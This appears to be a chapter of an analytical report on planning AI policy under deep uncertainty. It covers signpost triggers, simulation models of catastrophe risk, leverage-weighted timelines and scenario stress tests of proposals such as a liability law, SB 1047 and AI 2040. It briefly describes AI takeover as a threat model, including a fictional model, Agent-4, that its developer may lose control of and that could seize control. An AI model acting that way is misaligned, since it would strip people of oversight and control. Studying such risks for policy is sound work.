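So a planner who calls the adaptive policy robust is claiming that the warning will come early enough to act on. A stricter planner could treat late warning as a separate scenario, in which the policy scores 10. Maximin would then reject the policy no matter how good the signpost was.

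Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Suppose the signpost moves on the first day, and licensing takes six months to set up and helps only if it is in force by month 12. For the government to notice in time, a check then has to fall within the first six months. Checks every five years, like the water agency's, would give a 10% chance of that, yearly checks 50%, and quarterly checks 100%. If licensing takes more than a year to set up, it would come too late even with constant monitoring. A government that wants to rely on a trigger should therefore draft the licensing law and hire the staff beforehand, which costs money even if takeoff never comes.

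A more sensitive trigger would catch takeoff earlier but would also go off by mistake. If a false alarm during slow progress brings in licensing and cuts the score from 85 to 35, even a trigger that never misses takeoff has a lower expected value than light-touch rules once false alarms happen more than one time in six.

Secrecy makes signposts harder to choose. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, warns that where everyone has reason to keep information classified, a signpost may move only when it is already time to act. Public signposts have a different weakness, because companies can see them too. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn from experience and copy profitable rivals. The firms are not AI companies and the numbers don't come from any real industry. In one version, the regulator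 changed the rule and the level of auditing in response to rising harm or to firms crowding just inside the legal limit. An index of consumer harm fell from 0.202 to 0.194, but the share of firms close to the limit only fell from 41.1% to 40.9%. Harm fell further, to 0.177, when the regulator also made audits less predictable and intervened on signs of actual harm, mostly because of the second change. For AI, this suggests tying a trigger to incidents or dangerous capabilities where possible, since a company can more easily stay just below a fixed number such as an amount of computing power.

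### Attempts to model AI policy

People have proposed using these methods for AI several times. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* sketches a simulation in which developers, governments and users respond to one another, and which would test policies against tens of thousands of futures. It does not build the simulation and identifies no working version. In June 2026, Drescher still knew of nobody doing this for AI governance and proposed an open-source model, ideally with a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks.

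Most AI scenarios concern broad strategy. Drescher also wants models for operational questions, such as whether governments should buy spare chip-making machines in case of war, and for tactical ones. In one tactical example, China besieges Taiwan and a think tank has two days to present a policy to contacts at the US National Security Agency, with one version for an incoming Democratic government and another for a Republican one. Drescher argues that a handful of written scenarios cannot cover such situations. Three ways for China to move against Taiwan and four outcomes for Taiwan's chip factories already make twelve combinations, without counting what the US or Dutch government has done. Drescher calls this argument an assumption that needs testing, and also doubts whether think tanks have time to use such a tool.

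*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (2023) explains that the EMA Workbench, the free software package Drescher suggests, can already generate policies and futures, find the uncertainties that matter most, and score robustness in several ways. But it still needs a model of AI policy to run.

Several models now produce results for particular policies. Gan examines whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the limit on delay is meant to prevent a rival from overtaking. Both goals depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

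In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety and research were as productive as Gan estimated by fitting to the AI Futures Project's judgments. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay is 12 months, so it can last at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can keep the danger below the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

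In the approach Gan studies most closely, a developer does only safety research at first and then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to keep to the original pace, instead of half. Much of the rest can go to more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least about 21% more productive than the minimum that any rule would need. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years.

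The 0.57 is more useful than the 8%. It identifies a condition under which the whole class of plans fails, which is the kind of vulnerability scenario discovery is used to find. A government can also use it to decide what to measure. The 8% depends on many more guesses. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments and doesn't estimate either independently.

Related models show how much such guesses matter. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the probability of catastrophe under the same policy ranges from about 43% to 58%, depending on how much a 12-month pause is judged to reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three developers when they race and when they coordinate under a common rule. Coordination lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk from 75% to 4.1%. Making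 every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without coordination, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on international agreements to restrain AI, also starts from an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk, and states that its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

These results should not count as four independent findings, because the models start from the same two figures. Drescher worries that if several think tanks adapt one base model, they will all miss the same things. Readers could similarly miss problems with the two shared figures if they take agreement between the papers as confirmation.

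Other models leave out most of the detail to make the incentives clear. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the race to two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. When being first is worth more than the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate, even if they would be better off slowing down together. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive model in which a safety breakthrough can reach every company and leave their products as risky as before. Either model can expose a bad assumption in a plan, such as the belief that better safety research will automatically make AI safer, but neither is detailed enough to show whether a 72-hour reporting deadline is better than a 24-hour one.

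*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) compares specific measures. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. These actions can be combined into over two billion packages. An algorithm searched for packages that scored well on harm reduction, cost and public support. It usually chose one or two actions when all three counted equally, but an average of eleven across the three harms studied when only harm reduction counted, including some that experts had ruled out as illegal or unworkable.

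This method searches over many policies but tests them against only three short stories for each harm. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrites each story as if the policy were in force, and another step simulates how members of the public would rate the new version. Barnett and colleagues state that this measures perceived harm reduction. Whether the policy works in the rewritten story depends on what the language model writes.

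*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) checks its predictions more carefully. Its test, PolicyCast, uses 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Language models see only evidence from before a decision and predict whether a policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether the effect will be good or bad. Asking one model to consider everything, with examples of past policies, worked better than having several models play the people involved. These predictions are useful for judging whether a plan is politically realistic, but RDM needs much more than the direction of an effect.

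### The missing model

AI policy most lacks a credible model of how policies lead to outcomes. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce fifty years of history, but there is no record of AI takeoffs or catastrophic losses of control to check futures against. Sampling 10,000 combinations of inputs doesn't help if the equations are wrong, because every run uses the same equations. For instance, if a model doesn't allow developers to move abroad, strict licensing will score well in every run where such moves would have made it fail.

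RAND had this argument in 1982, while a British fleet was on its two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had occupied. Sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. Advocates of RDM now reply that the models should have been judged by whether they could help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them, rather than by their predictions.

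Advocates of simulating AI policy say much the same. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) values simulation for revealing unintended consequences. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) would first check the model against observed behaviour, then treat its results as hypotheses. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several different models, which at least makes the conclusion less likely to depend on one wrong equation.

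RAND's work on terrorism insurance is a good example for the advocates. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The cost to taxpayers depended partly on how generously future Congresses would compensate uninsured owners after an attack, which nobody could predict. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no compensation and concluded that the guarantee would cost money. As Lempert and colleagues describe, RAND varied compensation from 0 to 100% along with 16 other uncertainties, and found that almost any other level of compensation reversed the conclusion. RAND could therefore show that the official conclusion depended on one doubtful assumption without predicting what Congress would do. But it had a working insurance market to model and a commercial firm's estimates of attack risk, and nothing comparable exists for most questions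 about takeoff.

The advocates are right that a rough model can find problems. If a plan fails in a simulation, planners can trace the steps that led to the failure, check whether they could really happen, and fix the plan if so. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the model may leave out whatever would make the plan fail. A claim that an AI policy succeeds in 90% of simulated futures should therefore carry little weight for now.

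Smaller models would be easier to trust. For example, officials could use past cases to check a model of how long a regulator takes to receive a report, confirm it, and bring a new rule into force. That model could estimate q for an adaptive policy under different assumptions about takeoff speed, though it couldn't estimate the risk of catastrophe.

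## Whether to plan for all futures or for those where effort counts most

A plan that helps in only one scenario out of four is not robust, but it may still be the best use of somebody's time. Suppose a researcher's work makes no difference in three scenarios, because AI would be safe without it or dangerous even with it, but noticeably lowers the chance of disaster in the fourth. The work is worth doing if the fourth scenario is likely enough.

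The rival principle is to weight each future by its probability times the difference one's effort would make there. Leverage is the second of these quantities: how much difference a given effort makes if a particular future comes about. With π(s) for the probability of scenario s and L(s) for the leverage in it,

$$\text{weight}(s) = \pi(s) \times L(s)$$

This method applies expected value to the gap between two plans' payoffs, so scenarios where the plans do equally well don't affect the choice. In the invented licensing example, light-touch rules beat strict licensing by an expected 22 points. Slow progress adds 33 points to that lead, while takeoff subtracts 9.5 and continued progress subtracts 1.5. The gap between the two policies is widest under takeoff, but slow progress matters more to the choice because it is six times as likely.

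Besides probabilities, the principle needs estimates of leverage, and these are often guesses.

### Where a small push does most

In the simplest case, futures differ only in p, the probability of catastrophe. The odds of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), or 19 to 1 when p is 95%, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a given effort lowers the log-odds by the same small amount, ε, in every future. Writing ℓ for the log-odds,

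$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p)$$

so the effort lowers p by about ε × p(1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, which makes the effort about five times as useful in the first future. If ε is 0.1, the effort takes the first future from 50% to 47.5% and the second from 95% to 94.5%. At 5% the effect is as small as at 95%, because there is little risk left to remove.

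The result depends on the log-odds assumption, which suits a catastrophe with many possible causes, where removing one leaves the others. If a safety technique instead has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, leverage is proportional to p, the probability of catastrophe. The 95% future then offers almost twice as much leverage as the 50% future.

Some people, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think p is close to 1 in nearly every future. Yudkowsky has proposed that people try to maximise the log-odds of survival and think of this as helping humanity "die with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepts this goal but prefers an attitude from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind stops trying to limit the losses, works out which cards could still win the game, and plans for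 one of them to turn up, even if that is unlikely.

Unlike a card player, who knows what is in the deck, a planner has no list of the ways AI could still go well. Betting on the few that come to mind may ruin others. Someone convinced that only a treaty can help might, for example, make enemies at companies whose cooperation would have mattered. Ladish concedes part of this, warning against relying on one unlikely scheme and saying that playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them.

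Ladish's advice is also easily confused with planning for the worlds where humanity survives, which weights each future by π(1 − p) instead of πp(1 − p). Suppose two futures are equally likely and have catastrophe risks of 5% and 50%. A planner who assumes survival gives the first future 66% of the weight, although effort achieves little there. Under the log-odds assumption, weighting by leverage gives it 16%.

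Other planners aim at the worst case instead. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates how hard the alignment problem is, which is set by nature, from how competently civilisation responds. He wants to improve that competence wherever doing so adds the most expected value, and he doubts that extra resources are best used to ensure safety in even the worst case. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to dying if it is.

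Planners can prepare for every future while giving more attention to those where effort counts most. If hard alignment means a 95% risk, that future should still get about a fifth as much attention as an equally likely one with a 50% risk. Maximin, by contrast, would rank plans only by how they do in the hard future, even if the best plan barely helps there.

### Decision importance, adjusted for leverage

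The blog Multiplier applies the principle to AI timelines. It starts from when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out, rather than from the date when AI reaches some capability. Some of those decisions come before that date and some after, so there is no single deadline.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed a rough split in which 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Multiplier assumes that, compared with the middle two periods, effort does three times as much before 2029 and a third as much after 2036. Weighting the shares accordingly and rescaling them to 100% gives about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest.

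The multipliers are much less reliable than that result suggests. They are a crude adaptation of the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and according to the post, they may be totally wrong. The last two columns below repeat the calculation with flatter multipliers.

| Period | Importance | Adjusted with 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | Adjusted with 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | Adjusted with 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 |
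|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 21% | 28% |

With the flattest set, the years after 2036 again have the largest share. The period before 2029 ranks first only if its multiplier is above about 1.67, so the ranking depends on a number nobody has measured.

A particular decision can be more or less sensitive than the ranking. Multiplier considers someone choosing between a policy job now and a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028. The degree makes each later year 40% more productive until the end of 2036, after which it has no effect. Before any adjustment, studying costs the first period's 15 points and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree wins. It loses as soon as the first multiplier passes 1.2. Someone who is confident that early work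 counts even a quarter more than later work can therefore skip the degree without settling whether the true figure is 1.5 or 3. (This treats everything before 2029 as lost to the degree, which slightly overstates its cost.)

### The case for short timelines

Two reasons to think the first multiplier is above 1 are that work on scenarios where AI research is automated soon is more neglected and more tractable. If automation comes soon, few people will have prepared. With another decade, world leaders will probably pay attention and today's projects will have had time to produce results. Planners can also guess which companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved in the near term, while researchers planning for the 2040s have to speculate about all of these.

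The other reason is that a person who prepares for AI in 2028 can make a new plan if nothing dramatic has happened by then, while a person who prepared for 2040 cannot go back if AI arrives in 2028. This argument is persuasive for work that people can start later with little loss. It is weaker for work that has to be done in sequence over many years, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, because working harder at the end can't make up for a late start.

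### Labour or money, prevention or improvement

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept much of this case but think it leaves out half the calculation. Their reply, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, is a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

They start from the observation that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth only as much as the future it saves. If p is the probability of takeover and V is the value of a future without one, the expected value is (1 − p)V. Effort can improve either factor:

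$$\text{prevention} = (\text{reduction in } p) \times V$$

$$\text{improvement} = (1-p) \times (\text{increase in } V)$$

Improvement includes work such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, or protecting a society's ability to work out what is true. This work achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway, so other things being equal it is most valuable where AI takeover is least likely. MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because takeoff would probably be slower and safety research would have had longer to mature. They are unsure whether improvement work could increase V more or less on those timelines, but tentatively recommend that people doing it focus on timelines of ten years or more.

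For prevention, they estimated V on each date, treating it as the chance of a near-best future. They multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group takes control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people with good enough values hold power, and that those people avoid serious failures in working out what they want and bargaining over it.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's V | MacAskill's V |
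|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of three to five on how good the future will be, but both value a future without takeover more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, Taylor by 29% and MacAskill by 54%. A planner who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's numbers or 1.5 points on MacAskill's. These thresholds leave out how likely each scenario is, which the planner still has to multiply in.

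2045 would be preferable to 2035 only if the reduction were 58% to 93% larger. The upper figure looks too high, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 would lower that figure to about 75%.

The p(1 − p) formula can show how hard the first break-even is to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover risk is 50% in the 2027 scenario and 20% in the 2035 one. The same small shift in log-odds then removes 56% more risk in 2027 than in 2035, just enough to pass MacAskill's threshold. If the risk in 2035 is 30% instead, the shift removes only 19% more in 2027, and the 2035 scenario is the better one to plan for on either author's numbers.

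That comparison holds the amount of effort fixed, but labour and money differ in how much can be used well at a given time. Forethought judges that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately probably pass the break-even point for 2027. Funders probably do not, because new projects could hardly use tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Money can also grow if it is held for later. The effective altruism community's resources have grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply them by between two and six. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour that is about as capable as people and still under control.

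This is a problem for a funder whose wealth is in today's leading AI companies, because the funder would have the most money when it is hardest to spend well. According to the note, such investments do best if timelines are short, and on longer timelines the companies may crash or fall behind.

The estimates of V are rough. MacAskill and Taylor write that they could easily have put short timelines first had they made the estimates "on a different day". V falls after 2035 mostly because they expect China to be more likely to lead by then, and think extreme concentration of power is much more probable if it does. MacAskill puts that risk at 50% in China and 10–20% in the United States. A reader who rejects this judgement has much less reason to rank 2045 below 2035. The break-even is still useful because it replaces a vague preference for urgency with a question people can try to answer about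 their own work.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, objects to advice that everyone should plan for short timelines. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues for "broad" timelines. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the pace of scientific progress.

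Ord gives a 20% chance of this happening within five years, so a project that starts to produce benefits in five years loses about 20% of its expected value. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the interview, allows for a 50% loss. Either loss is small if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the quick alternative. One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, an organisation he founded for people who donate part of their income. Over about 17 years, 10,000 people joined it.

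Wiblin asked Ord about the reply from Greenblatt, who agrees that the uncertainty is wide but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, because they offer more leverage and because work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer. Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are likely, and gives about a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord accepted most of this and said he may have focused too much on the chance of being overtaken. But he doesn't think everyone should focus on short timelines. He thinks a person with an even chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 should probably keep going, and so should Yoshua Bengio, who is trying to develop a fundamentally different approach to alignment.

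A simple calculation can include both arguments. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if transformative AI takes more than five years and 3 if it comes sooner, using the multiplier from the previous example. A slow project is worth nothing in the early case and k in the late one. If the early case has a 20% chance, the quick project is worth 1.4 on average, and the slow project is worth more on average if k is above 1.75. If the early case has a 50% chance, k has to be above 4.

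A tenfold project passes both tests. It is less clear whether anyone can recognise such a project beforehand, since Ord chose Giving What We Can knowing that it had succeeded. A project with a one-in-five chance of being worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, has a k of 2, so it passes at 20% and fails at 50%. Ord guesses that about half of the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should be replaced by shorter ones.

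Ord also suspects that people avoid slow projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI overtakes them. The minimax regret rule counts that regret, but it also counts the loss from abandoning a good slow project when there turns out to be time. With k at 10, the largest regret is 9 for the quick project and 3 for the slow one, so the slow project is the better choice under this rule.

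One reader of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* objected that his milestones are vague and differ from one another. People may disagree for years about whether AI "could take over", and AI might make half of workers permanently unemployable at a very different time. This affects the calculation because the 20% is the chance of missing a deadline. A treaty campaign might have to succeed before AI can take over, while a plan for mass unemployment could still be useful afterwards, so each project needs its own deadline and discount.

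### One person and a whole field

Ord compares the situation to a town beneath a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. Neither measure is robust alone, because the evacuation plan won't save the buildings and the earthworks are useless if the eruption comes before they are finished.

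Nobody needs to work on both, though. Ord advises that the field as a whole should cover every plausible timeframe while individuals specialise. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly says in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that a new graduate and a senior government official needn't bet on the same timeline, because they have very different leverage.

A field should spread its effort across periods because returns diminish. Suppose that every doubling of effort within a period adds the same amount of value, in proportion to the period's weight w. If x is the share of the field's effort that goes to a period, the best division maximises the sum of w × ln x across periods, which means setting each share x equal to its weight w. If the adjusted shares were right, 44% of effort would therefore go to the period before 2029 and 13% to the years after 2036.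 But if a thousand people each read the same table and chose the top row, all their effort would go to the first period.

An individual adds too little to change the division, so the best choice is the period where w/x is highest. If the field already puts 60% of its effort into the first period and 5% into the last, the ratios are 0.73 and 2.6. A newcomer with no particular advantage then does about three and a half times as much good by working on the last period, which has the smallest weight, as by working on the first. One person's leverage therefore depends on what everybody else is doing, which a table of timelines leaves out. According to Multiplier, the AI safety field's division is probably close to the adjusted shares, in which case a newcomer should choose mainly by personal fit.

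Planning for all futures and planning for those where effort counts most lead to the same choice when work aimed at the most important future does no harm in the others. Research that assumes short AI timelines often meets this condition, because the people it trains can move to other problems if AI takes longer. The two approaches conflict mildly when an act is merely useless in most futures, like an evacuation plan in a decade without disasters. An individual can then focus on the futures where effort counts most, provided that colleagues are preparing for the others.

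The conflict is more serious when an action does damage in the futures it isn't meant for. If a foundation spends its whole endowment before 2029, it has nothing left for 2035, and the damage grows with the foundation's share of the field's money. The planner has to count such losses as negative leverage. A large organisation should therefore run stress tests that a single researcher can usually skip.

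Governments have both problems. A research ministry can fund twenty projects that each suit a different future, and it should judge them as a collection instead of rejecting every project that fails in three scenarios out of four. But a country has only one licensing law at a time, and it applies to everyone whichever future arrives. For such choices, a planner can study most closely the scenarios where effort counts most, but the law still has to be tolerable in the rest.

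## Testing policy proposals by writing out what would happen

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project asked anyone with a proposal for AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The project was already known for AI 2027, a detailed story in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and things end badly. Its reasoning was that a law has to be tolerable in every plausible future, so it should at least work in one.

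At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that no actor could do better by acting differently, given what everyone else is doing. The project compares the finished story to a blueprint. Submitting one isn't enough to earn a building firm the contract, but a client can reasonably reject a firm that has none.

Scenario scrutiny follows a single future closely, whereas wind-tunnelling judges a strategy across several. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, recommends the second approach.

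In the notation used earlier, a story in which a plan succeeds shows that w(c, s) ≥ t for one scenario s, which is not enough to make the plan robust. The writer can learn more from a story in which the plan fails. If the plan needs equipment that nobody has built, it will probably need that equipment in other futures too. But if it fails because of something peculiar to the story, it may still work in a different one.

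### Faults that a story can expose

Some proposals have almost no content. The project's example is a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI. Someone who tries to write out what would happen has to decide which countries take part and how those countries settle disagreements, and may discover they had no answer.

Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Past automation made countries richer and displaced workers found new jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people again. If AI automates all knowledge work, office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. Whoever writes the scenario has to say how many such jobs there are, and how long automated researchers will take to solve robotics and automate the manual ones too. Retraining fails only because of the scenario's premise. It could be quite sensible in the future Narayanan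 and Kapoor expect, where AI spreads slowly.

Planners can also stop too early. Many strategies amount to beating China to AGI, and the project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks "Then what?" If the United States wins with China a year behind, it could use that year to sabotage Chinese AI programmes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth. A plan to "win the race" leaves this choice open, though the options lead to very different worlds.

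A writer may also unknowingly assume that somebody will ignore their own incentives. For example, countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways out of it. Readers can test such assumptions by asking questions such as what would happen if the head of an AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if timelines were long enough for China to build its own chip supply chain.

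Finally, a plan can contradict itself or miss the main problem. The project's examples are a pause in AI development and a liability law.

### The pause that needed verification first

While drafting the project's next scenario, its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. They report that this also changed their priorities for current policy.

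Verification has the same lead-time problem as the licensing trigger. If verification takes two years to develop and a superhuman coder is eighteen months away, a government that waits until talks begin to start the research won't have it ready in time.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh, who worked closely with the project, found that many proposals became "messy and confusing" when traced through a scenario. The two priorities that survived were improving the government's understanding of AI and preparing to verify a deal. To prepare for verification, Marsh recommends a registry of AI chips and a ready-made plan for converting data centres to run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh does not list export controls on chips as a priority. Weakening China's position might bring it to the negotiating table, but it might also make the United States less willing to make a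 deal.

Harack (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance* three months before the project's post, without writing a story. The paper argues that near-term research and government action can make later agreements more likely by reducing their costs and the security concerns they raise. So ordinary analysis could have found the gap too. Drafting seems to have helped mainly by forcing the project to put the things it wanted in date order.

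The technology is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a hardware company that is building a pilot system on one rack of chips to check a data centre's work by recomputing it.

### One liability law in two stories

The project's example of a policy that misses the main problem is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. It places this law in the world of AI 2027, where a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a model called Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the model is aligned. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but if it shuts the model down, a Chinese rival that is two months behind will take the lead.

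Suppose Congress passed a strict liability law in 2026, so that developers must pay for harm their models cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. The law may have prevented some risky public releases. But OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally, and no outsider has suffered harm to sue over. If the model later seizes control, there may be no court left to award damages. So the threat of a lawsuit does little to change the most important decision, which is whether to keep using Agent-4.

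The project accepts that the law could do better if the main danger is malicious use, because the courts would still be operating afterwards. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down hospital computers. The developer expects to pay for any attack, and its insurer wants the model tested first. The tests reveal the danger, and the law works because the developer delays the release to add safeguards.

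Even if the story ends well, the writer should ask whether anyone in it could gain by acting differently. For example, the developer could release the model through a subsidiary with few assets, so that victims of a $2 billion attack could recover only $50 million. To prevent this, the proposed law would need to require insurance or make the parent company pay.

The law is the same in both stories, so how good it looks depends on which one the planner chose. Weighting the stories by leverage is one way to combine them. If the law cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in the misuse future and 0.1 in the race, it does most of its good in the misuse future even if the race is four times as likely. With probabilities of 20% and 80%, the reductions are 0.4 and 0.08 points. For a modest policy like this, the project suggests finding a story in which it matters, then asking how likely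 that story is and how much the writer had to change the expected future to reach it. The project criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still propose liability.

### Stories about the people who enforce a law

The project credits Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a lawyer and former Federal Trade Commission official, with an earlier use of scenarios to test AI legislation. His *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024) examined California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". Red-teaming usually means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Chilson looked for weaknesses in the bill by imagining how an official with bad incentives would use it.

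In the first story, it is 2030 and a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. A subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built partly on a large developer's model. The outage causes $400 million in damage, and a woman suffers kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. An ambitious prosecutor looks for someone to charge. The subcontractor has little money, so the prosecutor goes after the model's developer.

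The bill sets a threshold of $500 million but also covers other grave harms of "comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is close enough. The prosecutor then cites the accident itself as evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The case may never reach a judge, because companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and a settlement is still a win for the prosecutor.

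In the second story, an official who wants to stop AI development opens an investigation as soon as a developer submits its safety plan, even though there has been no accident. The official also asks a court to halt the work until the investigation ends.

An article from Brookings, a US think tank, is more favourable to the bill. It argues that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under existing law and that SB 1047 largely clarified what this means for the most advanced models. It also cites an amendment that restricted when the attorney general could sue, which makes the second story less plausible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so neither view was tested in practice.

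Chilson had opposed the bill from the start and deliberately made the prosecutor as aggressive as possible, so the stories are poor evidence of what would usually have happened. They are more useful for finding problems in the bill's wording. "Comparable severity" can be read broadly whether AI progress is fast or slow, and a legislator who supported the bill could have tightened the phrase without accepting any of Chilson's other views.

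### AI 2040 and its critics

The AI Futures Project had promised to release its next scenario with a "policy playbook" arguing for its recommendations. It published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) says that more than a dozen supplements set out the details.

In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. New AI chips go only to data centres that both countries can inspect, and developers publish their research. Either country can destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

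Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they would benefit from doing so. The equilibrium test therefore applies to every government except the one that would have to adopt the plan first. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a stress test cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

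This criticism is partly unfair, because every stress test has to assume that someone adopts the plan. But Plan A also needs support from Congress, the courts and later presidents for a decade, and the story should examine that support too. Friedman also argues that the terms that would attract Beijing, which give Chinese companies access to research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept.

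The blogger 1a3orn found a more specific gap in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, and American regulators want to ban the work. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees. 1a3orn points out that the deal contains no procedure for settling such disputes, although each country can cripple the other's economy if talks fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that muddling through case by case would still be better than having no deal. 1a3orn could make this criticism because the project had written out the episode instead of just calling for "international coordination".

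The policy researcher Séb Krier dislikes the format itself, arguing that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome and that detail makes it look more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that coherence is hard to achieve, because ideas that looked good kept turning out to conflict with other parts of the plan. Both could be right, because checking for consistency rules out stories that contradict themselves but still leaves the writer many unlikely ones to choose from.

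Drafting exposed an ordering problem with verification but not a similar one with domestic regulation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal publication, that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

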